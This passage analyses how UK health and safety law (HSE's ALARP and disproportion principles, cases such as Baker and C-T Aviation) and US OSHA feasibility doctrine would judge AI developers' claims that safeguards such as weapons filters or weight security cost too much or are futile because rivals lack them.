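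Suppose the delay would reduce the risk by an amount worth £8 million. As a rule of thumb, some HSE directorates start from a disproportion factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 10, the ceiling on costs is £80 million, so the developer has to accept the delay even if it loses £60 million in sales. It may refuse only if the loss from departing customers also counts, which would bring the total to £114 million. With a factor of 2, the ceiling is £16 million, so the lost sales alone would justify refusing.

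The developer would have to show that better scheduling could not reduce the £60 million before relying on it. If lost production is a strong reason for refusing a safety measure, HSE expects a plant's operator to consider installing it during planned maintenance. Similarly, an AI developer could build its screening system while the model was still in training. If it waited until the model was finished, it would be responsible for much of the delay.

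### Is lost market share a cost?

A developer has a reasonable case for counting the customers who leave as a cost of adding a safeguard. HSE lets a firm include business losses from a shutdown undertaken solely to install a measure, and on an ordinary reading those losses include customers who leave during the shutdown. The developer bears this loss and may never recover it.

Market share appears in the checklist only among the losses a firm may suffer after a major accident, along with reputation and share price. HSE does not require firms to consider these losses, but notes that they often influence decisions to invest in safer technology. They are therefore reasons for adding a safeguard, and a developer that counts the customers it would lose through delay should, in fairness, also count those it would lose after a catastrophe.

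HSE's principles also refer to productivity losses "resulting directly" from a measure. When a customer leaves for a rival whose model has no filter, the loss is partly due to the rival's choice. If every such loss counted, each firm's duty would shrink as its rivals became more careless, and the level playing field would disappear.

A firm's loss of a customer to a rival may still count as a sacrifice, even if society loses nothing because the rival gains the money. HSE measures the sacrifice to the firm, and a factory can presumably count lost production even when another factory makes up the shortfall.

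A sensible rule would distinguish lost sales from lost competitive position. A developer could claim for identifiable sales that it lost through the delay, if it had evidence such as cancelled contracts. It could not claim that falling behind would make investors less generous or leave it unable to train a competitive successor, because these claims concern its finances and the viability of its projects. HSE has not set out this rule, and a court might draw the line elsewhere. Still, the rule would exclude much of what developers mean by "losing the race", and they would have to prove the rest.

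### The essence of the business

HSE allows one exception that a developer might try to use. If a firm could not achieve "the very essence or ethos of the business" without a particular design, HSE could not reject that design in order to stop the business. It would ask only how far the firm could reduce the design's risks. HSE gives the example of a process whose more dangerous components are the only ones that can make the product. It expects such cases to be rare, since most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways.

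The best candidate in AI is probably a company that exists to publish models for anyone to download. A filter on the company's servers cannot protect a model that people run on their own computers. If a regulator accepted free downloading as the essence of the business, the company could keep publishing, but it would still have to take other reasonable measures, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or testing the model before release. A company that sold access through its servers would find it much harder to argue that being first to market was its essence, because it could sell the same product two months later.

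### Where the law does consider means

English law does sometimes expect less of people with less money. The leading case, *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), was an Australian appeal to the Privy Council. Lightning set fire to a tree on Goldman's land. He had it felled but left the fire to burn itself out, and the wind carried it to his neighbours' properties. Lord Wilberforce held that the law should require of a landowner what was reasonable in his circumstances, including his physical and financial resources. Goldman still lost, because he could have put the fire out with water at little trouble or expense.

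The Court of Appeal adopted this approach for England in *Leakey v National Trust* (1980), after earth slid from a natural mound onto the houses below. The National Trust, which owned the mound and knew of the danger, was liable. Lawyers call the obligation in these cases a measured duty of care.

The law is lenient because the landowner did not create the danger. It arose naturally, and removing it might cost more than he owned. An AI developer trains its model deliberately and sells it for profit. A closer parallel would be a small volunteer-run website where a stranger had posted a dangerous model. Its owners might plead lack of money if expected to inspect every upload, but they would struggle to explain why they couldn't delete a file they knew about. Both court cases were also civil disputes between neighbours, so neither reduces the criminal duty in the 1974 Act.

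A firm's finances matter more after conviction, when the court sets the fine. In *Howe* the Court of Appeal cut the total fine from £48,000 to £15,000. The Independent reports that a company that says it cannot afford a fine should supply its accounts in good time, and that a court could assume it was able to pay if it deliberately withheld them. A fine should not generally put the firm at risk of bankruptcy, but some offences might be so serious that the defendant "ought not to be in business".

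The Sentencing Council's guideline, in force since February 2016, ties fines to turnover. For the most serious category of health and safety offence, the starting point is £250,000 for a firm with turnover of up to £2 million, and £4 million for a firm with turnover of £50 million or more. Courts can then adjust the figure. Cost-cutting at the expense of safety is an aggravating factor, and profit from a deliberate breach was already one in *Howe*.

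This makes the affordability argument risky for a defendant. If a developer produced internal papers showing that it had dropped a filter to protect its revenue, and the court found that the filter was reasonably practicable, the papers would be no defence and could lead to a larger fine. The court might still reduce the fine if the company's accounts showed that it was poor.

### When nobody else takes the precaution

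If a developer short of money argues that it does as much as anyone else, the classic answer is an American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges north from Virginia ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to seek shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York held the tugs' owners liable. He wrote that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The low price of a receiver strengthened the case against the owners.

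American negligence cases do not bind British courts, but HSE takes much the same view. It warns that a universal practice "may not necessarily be good practice or reduce risks ALARP", and tells firms not to assume that it does. *Edwards* is consistent with this.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as a standard that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a firm applies it properly to a relevant case. An unwritten industry habit can qualify, but only if it is well defined and established and takes proper account of the risks, the sacrifice needed to reduce them, and what is technically feasible. It should also favour removing a hazard over relying on procedures or protective equipment.

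Once HSE has recognised a practice as good, it treats that practice as a minimum. A firm cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against it unless the firm's alternative is at least as effective. In high-hazard situations that the practice does not fully cover, the firm may have to do more. So if most AI developers screened requests for weapons help and a regulator recognised screening as good practice, the remaining developers would have to match it. If no developer screened, that would be very little evidence that screening was not required.

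HSE is more lenient about existing plant, where fitting a new measure can cost more than designing it in from the start. By analogy, a developer might have a better excuse for not adding a safeguard to an old model already built into customers' products than to one it has yet to release.

### When accepted practice did help: *Baker*

English courts have been more willing to accept custom as a defence than the court was in *The T.J. Hooper*. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory at 15, and for 18 years the noise there was about 85 decibels. It left her with slight hearing loss, for which the trial judge would have awarded £5,000. But a government code of practice from 1972 had set the limit for an eight-hour day at 90 decibels, while warning that this would not remove all risk. She sued for negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep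 workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

She lost in the UK Supreme Court by three votes to two. The majority held that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Lord Mance said that safety depended on the knowledge and standards of the time. He added that general practice could also bear on what was reasonably practicable, though it was "no more than a factor". The case is among the best authorities an AI developer could cite for the custom argument, but it has three limits.

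Mrs Baker's employer had followed an official code prepared by an expert committee, not merely the habits of other factories. A developer that pointed to its rivals' safety frameworks would have no such code to rely on. In an earlier case on industrial deafness, Mr Justice Mustill said that courts should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow", but that an employer could not escape liability simply by proving that others were just as negligent.

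Lord Dyson explained that even an official code might not protect an employer if heavy lobbying had lowered its standards, if it covered a field where apathy had prevailed, or if it had fallen behind the science. Lord Kerr, who dissented, thought the 1972 code had given employers plenty of warning. Employers could read in it that some workers would be at risk below 90 decibels, and from 1976 they could use a published method to estimate how many.

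An employer's own knowledge could also make it liable earlier. Courtaulds, a large textile group, and the hosiery maker Pretty Polly were in breach from the start of 1985, five years before the average employer, because both had understood by early 1983 that noise below the limit was harming some workers. Courtaulds had opposed a stricter European limit on economic and competition grounds, without claiming that the noise was harmless. The trial judge took this as evidence that it knew about the danger, so its argument about competitiveness helped to establish its liability.

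Lord Mance would have treated the two companies like everyone else. He thought it perverse to penalise firms for taking noise more seriously than their competitors, but his view did not win a majority. His objection has some force. Guy Warwick, a small clothing manufacturer, had never surveyed its noise, and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the 1972 code. It still counted as an average employer and had five more years than Courtaulds to act.

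A leading AI developer looks more like Courtaulds than Guy Warwick. It tests its models for dangerous abilities and often publishes the results, so it may know more about the danger than any outsider. If it found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, its rivals' failure to add a filter would be a poor reason to leave one out. Lord Mance's objection applies here too, because a developer might test less in order to know less. An employer is also responsible for what it ought to know, which partly meets the objection, but Guy Warwick's treatment suggests that this rule does not always work.

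A government could strengthen the custom argument by issuing an official code for frontier models. A developer that followed the code could cite *Baker* until new knowledge, including its own test results, showed that the code was inadequate. If developers had lobbied heavily to weaken the code, Lord Dyson's exception might stop them from relying on it.

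## How US workplace law tests what an industry can afford

HSE does not accept a firm's own finances as an excuse. American law does take money into account in rules on toxic substances at work, but the test is what a whole industry can afford. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, writes these rules under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970.

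Section 6(b)(5) of the Act requires OSHA to choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health. The Act doesn't define "feasible", so the courts have had to. They distinguish technological feasibility (whether firms can physically meet the standard) from economic feasibility (whether the industry can bear the cost).

The Act is useful here because judges have spent decades deciding how much competitive damage a safety rule may do. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI model is not a toxic substance and the people a misused model would harm are mostly not its developer's employees.

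### Asbestos, imports and firms that lag

In June 1972 OSHA gave manufacturers four years to cut asbestos dust from 5 million to 2 million fibres per cubic metre of air. Unions thought this was too slow and sued. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. Hodgson* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent two issues back to the Secretary of Labor and rejected the rest of the unions' case.

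The court accepted that OSHA could consider cost. Judge McGowan wrote that a prohibitively expensive standard is not feasible, and that Congress had not meant to protect employees by putting their employers out of business. But he wrote that a standard could be feasible even if it burdened employers financially and reduced their profits. He also thought the Act allowed for the "economic demise" of an employer that had lagged behind its industry on safety and could not afford to catch up as quickly as the others. An AI developer that had put off securing its model weights while its rivals paid to secure theirs would be in much the same position.

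McGowan then gave two examples, which he called tentative, of how competition might matter. If only a few leading firms could make the changes quickly, OSHA might have to delay the standard to avoid concentrating the industry in their hands. OSHA could also consider whether the standard would leave the industry unable to compete with imports or substitute products. He did not say how large either effect had to be.

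Asbestos companies had already made the argument about imports. The Cry Wolf Project's *Quote* pages, which collect industry statements about regulation, include testimony from OSHA's hearings in March 1972. Guy Gabrielson, president of the manufacturer Nicolet Industries, said that an uneconomic standard would force Americans to buy asbestos products abroad. An asbestos trade association official said that some product lines would become uncompetitive and their plants would close, according to the project. The magazine Multinational Monitor (1978) reported that when OSHA proposed a limit of 500,000 fibres in 1975, the industry produced studies predicting that foreign competition would put many firms out of business. These forecasts came from businesses that would have to pay for the standard, so a regulator would have good reason to check them against actual prices and import volumes.

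### Power presses

In *American Federation of Labor & Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Brennan* (1975), the Third Circuit applied McGowan's reasoning to metal-stamping presses. In 1971 the Secretary of Labor had adopted a private standards body's rule that operators should never need to put their hands between the dies, the parts that shape the metal. The Secretary revoked the rule in 1974, after employers complained that guards and other devices already gave enough protection. Automatic feeding was incompatible with as many as 47% of press operations, and the cost of the rule would probably have put many small workshops out of business.

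The unions replied that Congress had wanted this result. The court disagreed and held that the Secretary could consider the risk of "massive economic dislocation". It also reasoned that if most of an industry could not afford a standard, firms would evade it and the government could not enforce it against them all.

The Secretary still had to reconsider. He had shown that the rule would not work for every press, but he had not explained why he could not keep it for the presses where it would work. He had also treated guards and the rule about hands as alternatives, although the original standard required both.

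The Coal Board made a similar mistake in *Edwards*. A rule requiring AI companies to use filters might have to exempt those that publish their models for anyone to download, but that is no reason to exempt a company that runs its model on its own servers.

### Lead, and the survival of an industry

In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. At least 800,000 workers in more than 40 industries were exposed to lead. Both unions and companies challenged the standard. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the standard but told OSHA to reconsider whether it was feasible for a number of the industries.

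Under this judgment, a standard can be feasible even if it threatens the survival of some companies. It is infeasible if it threatens the existence of the industry or causes massive dislocation. A very high total cost does not prove infeasibility by itself. The court compares the cost with the industry's financial health and profits, and considers how much it would raise consumer prices. It also considers whether the standard would wreck the industry's competitive stability, for example by treating competing firms differently or leaving too few of them.

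OSHA dealt with much of this through deadlines. Employers had to meet the new limit immediately but could use respirators at first. Each industry then had one to ten years to meet it by changing its equipment and working methods. Competing firms had the same deadline, so none could undercut another by waiting. A law on AI could similarly make developers restrict access to a dangerous model at once, but give them several years to build data centres secure enough to protect its weights.

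OSHA may also require a level of protection that no plant has yet achieved, provided it has substantial evidence that companies acting vigorously and in good faith can develop the technology. Under the same rule, a regulator could set a deadline for reaching the highest level of security for model weights, despite RAND's doubts about that level, if it had evidence that developers could meet the deadline. It would have more trouble justifying the requirement if developers needed help from national security agencies that had not agreed to give it.

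OSHA doesn't need exact costs, but it must estimate their likely range and effect on the industry. It can start from companies' own figures and reduce them if a company has ignored tax credits or productivity gains, or has counted equipment it already uses. It must identify each error and its size. Excluding what a company already has in place could matter a great deal for AI, because a rule requiring the protections Anthropic already has against chemical and biological weapons would cost it little extra, however much it had spent on them.

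### Cotton dust and cost-benefit analysis

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, a lung disease that can disable textile workers. When OSHA limited the dust, the textile industry argued that the agency should have weighed the costs of the limit against its benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981).

The U.S. Supreme Court held that "feasible" means "capable of being done". Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except feasibility, so OSHA did not have to weigh them again. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Textile Mfrs. Inst., Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the Act's general definition of a standard might imply some comparison of costs and benefits, but not when OSHA regulates a toxic substance under section 6(b)(5).

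This differs greatly from the British test. Suppose a safeguard would cost AI developers $400 million a year and prevent harm worth $10 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the British ceiling is $100 million, so they could refuse it. Under the American test, a regulator could require it if the industry could afford $400 million. Suppose another safeguard would cost $50 billion a year, prevent harm worth $20 billion, and bankrupt every developer. The British ceiling is $200 billion, so they would have to adopt it or stop the activity. Under the American test, it would be infeasible.

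OSHA must find a significant risk before setting a standard, as a plurality of the Supreme Court held in a 1980 case about benzene. Once it has found one, the American test is stricter with employers than the British test about measures that achieve little, and more lenient about measures that would destroy an industry.

Courts also examine feasibility separately for each industry. Before the cotton dust case reached the Supreme Court, the appeals court upheld the standard except for the cottonseed oil industry, because it could not tell why OSHA thought that industry could comply. The judgment, published by Justia, told OSHA to explain its conclusion or reconsider it, but did not find the standard infeasible for that industry. An AI regulator might similarly need separate findings for companies that train frontier models and for small firms that adapt them.

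### OSHA's screens for revenue and profit

OSHA uses a rule of thumb to find industries that a standard might endanger. If the yearly cost of compliance is below 1% of an industry's revenue and below 10% of its profit, OSHA generally presumes that the standard is economically feasible unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the cost is above either threshold, OSHA investigates further. It may look at whether firms can raise their prices and how many would close, and it may still find the standard feasible.

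OSHA used these screens for its 2016 rule on silica, a dust that workers breathe when they cut stone or concrete. JD Supra's *Is OSHA's New Silica Rule Dust in the Wind?* explains that the rule limited exposure to an average of 50 micrograms per cubic metre over an eight-hour day. This halved the old limit for general industry and cut it by 80% for construction. OSHA estimated that the rule would cost about $1.03 billion a year across some 676,000 workplaces, or roughly $1,500 each on average.

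That average would easily pass at a workplace with $1 million in revenue and $50,000 in profit, where it would be 0.15% of revenue and 3% of profit. It would fail at a workplace with $100,000 in revenue, where it would be 1.5% of revenue. OSHA therefore has to look at separate industries, and at small firms within them, because it can learn very little from the $1.03 billion total about who will struggle.

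The D.C. Circuit rejected all five of industry's objections to OSHA's silica rule, according to Justia's *North America's Building Trades Unions v. OSHA* (2017). Mondaq's *OSHA's Silica Rule Upheld on Most Grounds* reports that the court found compliance feasible for industry. To show that the rule was technologically feasible, OSHA had to show that controls could meet the limit in most of a typical firm's operations, so a company could not defeat the rule by finding one job where they failed. Unions won on one point, and OSHA had to reconsider its refusal to let doctors recommend moving workers away from the dust.

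### A worked example for AI

In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue run rate was over $47 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so for a growing company it can be well above revenue over the past twelve months. At $47 billion a year, 1% of revenue is $470 million.

Suppose a rule required each developer to spend $300 million a year on protecting its model weights. Much of this cost would be the same for small and large developers, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. The table shows an imaginary industry made up of Anthropic and three invented competitors.

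| Developer | Yearly revenue | 1% of revenue | $300 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $47 billion | $470 million | 0.64% |
| B | $20 billion | $200 million | 1.5% |
| C | $10 billion | $100 million | 3% |
| D | $2 billion | $20 million | 15% |
| All four | $79 billion | $790 million | 1.5% (total cost $1.2 billion) |

Anthropic's ability to pay would not settle whether the rule was feasible. Anthropic passes the revenue screen but the industry fails it, so OSHA would ask what would happen to the other three developers. B and C might raise their prices by 1.5% and 3%, but Anthropic could cover its costs with a much smaller increase and take some of their customers. If all three competitors closed, the rule would have reduced four developers to one, the sort of concentration McGowan had in mind. A regulator could give the competitors longer to comply or let them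 share a secure data centre.

A different rule could be feasible even if it left one weak firm in trouble. Suppose developers had to screen requests for help with weapons, and this cost Anthropic, B and C 0.4% of their revenue. D had put off building a screening system and would have to pay $60 million, or 3% of its revenue. The total would be $368 million, about 0.47% of the industry's revenue. D might go out of business, but the law doesn't guarantee that every employer will survive, and D's delay would weaken its case further.

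The profit screen is a bigger problem for AI developers. When an industry's profit is below 10% of its revenue, the profit screen is the stricter of the two, because 10% of the profit is less than 1% of the revenue. If Anthropic made a profit of 5% of its revenue, or $2.35 billion, the limit would be $235 million, and the $300 million cost of the security programme would exceed it.

A developer that spent everything it earned on training larger models would report no profit, so even a very cheap filter would fail the profit screen, although the company could pay for it by training a slightly smaller model. A regulator that relied on this screen alone would therefore be most lenient towards the developers that were competing hardest. *Steelworkers* refers to an industry's financial health as well as its profitability, so a regulator could also consider how much developers were raising from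 investors and why they were making losses.

### When the rivals are abroad or the model is free

These calculations assume that every competitor has to follow the rule. OSHA's standards apply to American workplaces, so a foreign factory can sell its products in the United States without meeting them. This is why McGowan mentioned imports. American firms that all have to buy the same equipment can all raise their prices, unless customers can buy the same goods from abroad for less.

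An AI regulator would first have to decide which companies' revenue to count. Suppose foreign developers earned another $50 billion from American customers but did not have to follow the security rule. If the regulator added their revenue to the $79 billion, the $1.2 billion cost would fall from 1.5% to 0.93% of the total, and the rule would pass the revenue screen even though the four American companies had no more money than before. The regulator should therefore measure costs against only the companies that pay them, and treat the foreign developers as a threat to those companies' sales.

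That threat may be small if the safeguard only affects price. A 1.5% increase would add 30 cents to a $20 monthly subscription, and few people would switch to a foreign model to save that much, though businesses that send millions of requests might. Both groups would probably care more if the safeguard refused legitimate requests or slowed answers, so a developer that predicts heavy losses should have evidence of how customers reacted to such changes in the past.

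Unlike OSHA, lawmakers could also apply a rule to any model sold to American customers, wherever the developer trained it. If the government could enforce the rule against foreign companies that sell access through their own servers, those companies would face the same costs as domestic ones, and the argument about imports would be much weaker.

Models that anyone can download are a harder case, and they resemble McGowan's substitute products. A company might cancel a paid subscription and run a free model on its own machines. A rule on sales would not reach a model that a foreign developer gave away, and it could do little about copies already downloaded. If many customers could switch cheaply, developers would have a serious argument that the rule threatened their industry.

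The revenue screen also works badly for a company that gives its model away. The company may earn nothing from the model directly, so any safeguard would cost more than 1% of the model's revenue. But it may easily afford the safeguard if the model supports a large advertising business. If a regulator counted only the model's revenue, companies could use free release as an excuse for having no safeguards. The regulator would do better to look at the business the model supports.

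Even a good argument about foreign or free rivals would not necessarily defeat a rule. *Hodgson* allows the regulator to consider these rivals, and McGowan suggested delaying a rule if it threatened to concentrate the industry. A regulator might also exempt firms that could not feasibly comply, an option the Third Circuit expected the Secretary to consider for power presses.

When asbestos production moves abroad, most of the dust moves with it, so American workers are safer even if foreign workers are not. But a foreign AI model can still help someone attack an American hospital. Feasibility analysis is about whether the industry would survive, so a regulator would have to examine this danger separately.

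### When one firm wants an exemption

Once a standard is in force, an employer has much less room to argue about competition. The cotton dust standard required firms to reduce dust through equipment and working methods "except to the extent that the employer establishes that such controls are not feasible", which put the burden of proof on the employer. The D.C. Circuit read such standards as requiring an employer to try to install the controls as far as current technical knowledge and its own finances allowed, and to use respirators to make up the difference, even if it claimed the controls were infeasible.

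This is more lenient than HSE's position, because the firm's own finances can matter. But an employer short of money must still protect its workers from the dust. Developer D might prove that it could not afford the whole $300 million security programme. It would then have to buy what protection it could and perhaps, as the equivalent of providing respirators, keep its most dangerous model off the market until it could do more.

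The Act also lets OSHA grant variances, or permissions to depart from a standard. An employer can get a permanent variance only if its workplace is as safe as it would be under the standard. A temporary variance is for an employer that cannot comply in time because it lacks staff, materials or equipment, or has not finished building work. It generally lasts up to a year, and renewals can extend it to about three years. Neither kind is for an employer that could comply but would lose customers to a rival.

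A firm's size can still affect the penalty, as in Britain. In July 2025 the Department of Labor extended a 70% penalty reduction to employers with up to 25 workers. This lowers the penalty for a small firm but does not change what the standard requires.

A developer worried about foreign competition would therefore need to raise the concern while the regulator was still writing the rule. Unions and rival companies could then challenge its figures, and any concession could apply to every firm in the same position. OpenAI, by contrast, can invoke its clause about rivals after the requirements are in place, without having to show that keeping them would threaten the industry or even OpenAI itself.

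## Whose risk a developer has to reduce

OpenAI's clause about rivals lets it weaken a safeguard if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That condition is about risk to the whole world, but a safety duty usually covers one firm's conduct. A developer that calls a safeguard futile because of its rivals therefore has to explain why overall risk should determine its own duty, and British law gives little support for that.

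### Own-undertaking risk and total risk

Own-undertaking risk is the risk from the duty holder's own activity. Total risk is the risk to society from all developers' models together.

Suppose companies A and B offer equally capable models without a weapons filter, and criminals use each model to cause an average of ten deaths a year. A then adds a filter that stops every dangerous request, but nine tenths of the harm moves to B's model, which criminals now use to cause nineteen deaths a year. A has cut its own-undertaking risk from ten deaths a year to none, but the total risk has fallen only from twenty to nineteen.

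Both figures are correct, so the value of the filter depends on which one the law uses. According to the futility argument, A need not reduce the risk from its own model because the total risk has hardly changed. That follows only if A's duty is to reduce the total risk, an assumption that developers rarely state and that the backfire argument also depends on.

HSE's term "societal risk" means the risk of large numbers of people being killed at one time, though a developer could easily take it to mean total risk. A single company's model could therefore create a societal risk without any contribution from its rivals. HSE wants judgements about gross disproportion to reflect societal risk, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. If a company's model could help someone start an epidemic, the company would have to do more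 under HSE's approach.

### Danger from a firm's own business

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires an employer to ensure that other people "are not thereby exposed to risks", where "thereby" refers to how the employer conducts its business. According to the Court of Appeal in *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015), the prosecution must prove that there was a material risk to non-employees whom the business might affect, and that the risk was materially related to the business. A material risk is one that is real rather than trivial, fanciful or hypothetical. The prosecution does not have to prove anything about the danger those people face from other businesses.

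In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors found that cooling towers at one of the museum's buildings contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not shown an actual risk to the public. The court held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger, as HSE notes in its principles. On this reasoning, a developer could be in breach before any criminal had used its model, and a rival's model would not change that. If a hotel across the street had also had contaminated towers, the museum's would still have exposed passers-by to possible danger.

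The risk must still come from the developer's business, even though a criminal would do the harm. HSE says a firm's control over the conditions of work and the place where the activity happens is very important, though not always decisive. A company that runs its model on its own servers has this kind of control over every answer. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control, but it first decides whether to publish them and what to remove beforehand. A prosecutor would probably concentrate on that decision.

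Employers have tried to blame other people's behaviour before. In *Controlled risks*, Veal describes two men collecting litter beside a dual carriageway for the waste company Veolia, one on foot and the other driving a van slowly behind him. When the van pulled partly into the road to get round a post, a lorry hit it from behind, and the van killed the man on foot. Veolia argued that the risk came from a member of the public's negligent driving, which it did not control. The court heard Veolia's appeal together with one from Tangerine Confectionery, where a worker had died inside a sweet-making machine. Tangerine said it could not have foreseen that he would enter the machine without isolating it as instructed.

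Both companies lost in 2011. *Sweet tangerine* (McManus and Balysz, 2011) reports fines of £225,000 for Veolia and £300,000 for Tangerine. Veal, whose firm represented parties in the cases, explains that the court distinguished the cause of the risk from the cause of the accident. Sending people to work beside moving traffic was part of Veolia's business, although it did not control the lorry. Similarly, a developer controls whether its model gives instructions to a criminal, even if it does not control the criminal.

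HSE takes a similar approach in its principles. A firm has to assess only the risks that it can control, or whose consequences it can mitigate, through the way it runs its operations. These include external events that it cannot prevent but whose consequences it can make less serious.

A developer could argue that a deliberate crime is different, because none of these cases involved someone who meant to do harm. That argument would probably fail, although a court would be deciding a new point. HSE expects firms to consider reasonably foreseeable behaviour as well as events, and a developer that tests whether its model will help with weapons has foreseen that someone might ask for that help.

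Another company's part in creating a danger doesn't necessarily excuse a company either. *R. v EGS Ltd* (2009) concerned a nine-year-old boy who reached through a gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button. The gate opened and crushed him. EGS had installed the electrical components. Its director said he had taken no part in the change to the pillar that left the gap, and a witness from a large equipment supplier said it was common practice to put the button there. The trial judge ruled that EGS had no case to answer. The Court of Appeal let the case continue because the prosecution did not have to prove that EGS had caused the accident, but it did not decide whether EGS was guilty.

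The main contractor and the company that made the gates were also on trial. According to Veal, more than one person can have a duty at the same time. If developers A and B each had a model that could help with the same attack, both could therefore have a duty, and B's failure to add a filter would not release A from its own.

### Similar dangers elsewhere

*C-T Aviation* is the closest of these cases to the futility argument. C-T, a small design company, changed the road layout at Luton Airport after the terrorist attack on Glasgow Airport in 2007. Passengers had been able to walk from the drop-off area to the terminal without meeting traffic, but now had to cross an access road. In May 2009 a lorry waiting at the new crossing moved off and killed Mary Whiting, who was 79. The driver said she had been in his blind spot.

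The crossing had no give-way lines to keep lorries back, and a wide gap in the railings let people step into the road beside the marked crossing. C-T argued that collisions between pedestrians and vehicles are an everyday risk that society tolerates, and that this crossing was no different from many others. A jury convicted C-T and the airport's operator, and the Court of Appeal dismissed C-T's appeal.

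The judges also saw "considerable force" in an argument by the prosecution's barrister. He had said that treating similar risks elsewhere as a complete answer to a prosecution would rewrite the test in section 3, and that comparisons with places where standards were low could lead to a "race to the bottom". A developer that defends its missing filter by pointing to a rival without one invites the same race to the bottom.

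The remark is helpful, but it does not bind later courts because the judges did not need it to decide the appeal. They were also considering whether similar risks could be a complete answer, so such risks might still be a partial one. And C-T was only making a comparison, so the court did not have to consider whether people would switch to a riskier alternative. Mrs Whiting would not have gone to another airport to use a worse crossing if C-T had designed a safer one, but a criminal whom one model refuses can try another.

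*R v Porter* (2008) might help a developer more. A young child was hurt jumping down steps at a school, and the Court of Appeal allowed the headmaster's appeal against conviction. The steps were well built and unexceptional, and one of the judges called such a fall "part of the ordinary incidence of everyday life". On this basis, a developer could fairly say that its model creates no material risk by repeating what is in a school chemistry textbook, but it could not say this of a model that guides a novice through making a pathogen. Such help does not become part of everyday life just because one other company offers it, though the developer's argument might be stronger if such models had been common for years without incident.

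### The present situation

A rival's model is therefore unlikely to stop the duty from arising. It may matter more when the developer then has to prove that a further safeguard was not reasonably practicable, because the safeguard's benefit looks smaller when a free alternative exists.

HSE says a firm should measure both the risk reduction and the sacrifice from "the present situation". A developer could argue that this situation includes every model already on the market, so it should assess its filter's benefit given that criminals can already download an unprotected model. Even on this reading, the developer could not rely on a model that a rival was only expected to release next year.

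But the phrase more naturally refers to the firm's own installation, with the protections it has now. When a firm is still building an installation, HSE starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. An unreleased model is more like a plant under construction. If screening requests for help with weapons were recognised good practice, the developer would have to start from a model that has this screening and ask what else to add, rather than ask whether the screening was worthwhile.

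A developer that wants to remove an existing filter faces a similar difficulty. HSE allows a firm to relax its controls when circumstances change, provided that the firm still reduces risks as low as is reasonably practicable. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a document for inspectors of major hazards that HSE has since withdrawn, said that relaxation would be exceptional. Its two examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a significant fall in the number of people at risk.

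In both of HSE's examples, the firm's own activity has turned out to be less dangerous or has fewer potential victims. A rival's release doesn't make the developer's model less dangerous or reduce the number of people it could harm. The model can still give a criminal the same help, and the only change is that he could now get it elsewhere. OpenAI's clause about rivals is therefore not much like HSE's examples.

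### When a safeguard moves the risk

HSE's rule on transferred risk gives the futility argument its best support in this tradition. When a safety measure protects one group by moving danger from the same hazard to another group, HSE subtracts the added risk from the measure's benefit. Its example is a ventilation system that protects workers by pumping fumes outside, where the public breathes them. If the system prevented ten deaths among workers and caused nine among neighbours, its net benefit would be one death prevented.

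Company A could describe its weapons filter in the same way. The hazard is an AI model that gives instructions for making a weapon, and the filter has moved nine tenths of the harm to B's model. On this view, British law already takes risks to other people into account when a safeguard increases them, so A should be able to subtract the nine extra deaths caused by B's model from the filter's benefit.

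The HSE document on major hazards described a site that stores a hazardous substance in drums instead of in bulk, which makes the neighbours safer but exposes the workers who change the drums to more risk. Inspectors had to consider the added risk, "but only to the extent over which the duty holder exercises control". The company chooses the drums and decides how its workers will handle them. It also decides where the ventilation system releases the fumes. But A does not decide what B's model will answer or where a refused user goes next, so under this qualification A could not subtract the nine deaths.

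A's lawyer would point out that the regulator has withdrawn this document, and that the passage on transferred risk in HSE's principles has no such qualification. But under those principles, the assessment as a whole still covers only risks that the firm can control or mitigate. If A claimed enough influence over B's model to count those nine deaths, the prosecution could ask what A had done to prevent them. For example, A could have offered B its filter or warned B about the users A had refused.

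The transfer rule makes much more sense within a single company. Suppose users refused by A's new model switch to A's older model, which has no filter. A controls both models, so it should count the harm that moves between them, and the new filter on its own would prevent little harm. But A could also put a filter on the older model. HSE expects a firm to choose the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. A would therefore have to consider the two filters together, and could not use the lack of a filter on one model to justify leaving the other without one.

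A court might instead treat B's model as a different hazard. HSE illustrates this with scaffold fans, the sloping barriers that protect passers-by from falling objects. Scaffolders run a greater risk of falling when they put the fans up, and the firm has to control that risk separately. It should leave the fans out only if the risk to the scaffolders would still be greater than the risk to the public once both were properly controlled. The backfire argument has a similar structure, but it usually depends on the rival being careless, so a developer that had to assume B's model was properly controlled would lose most of it.

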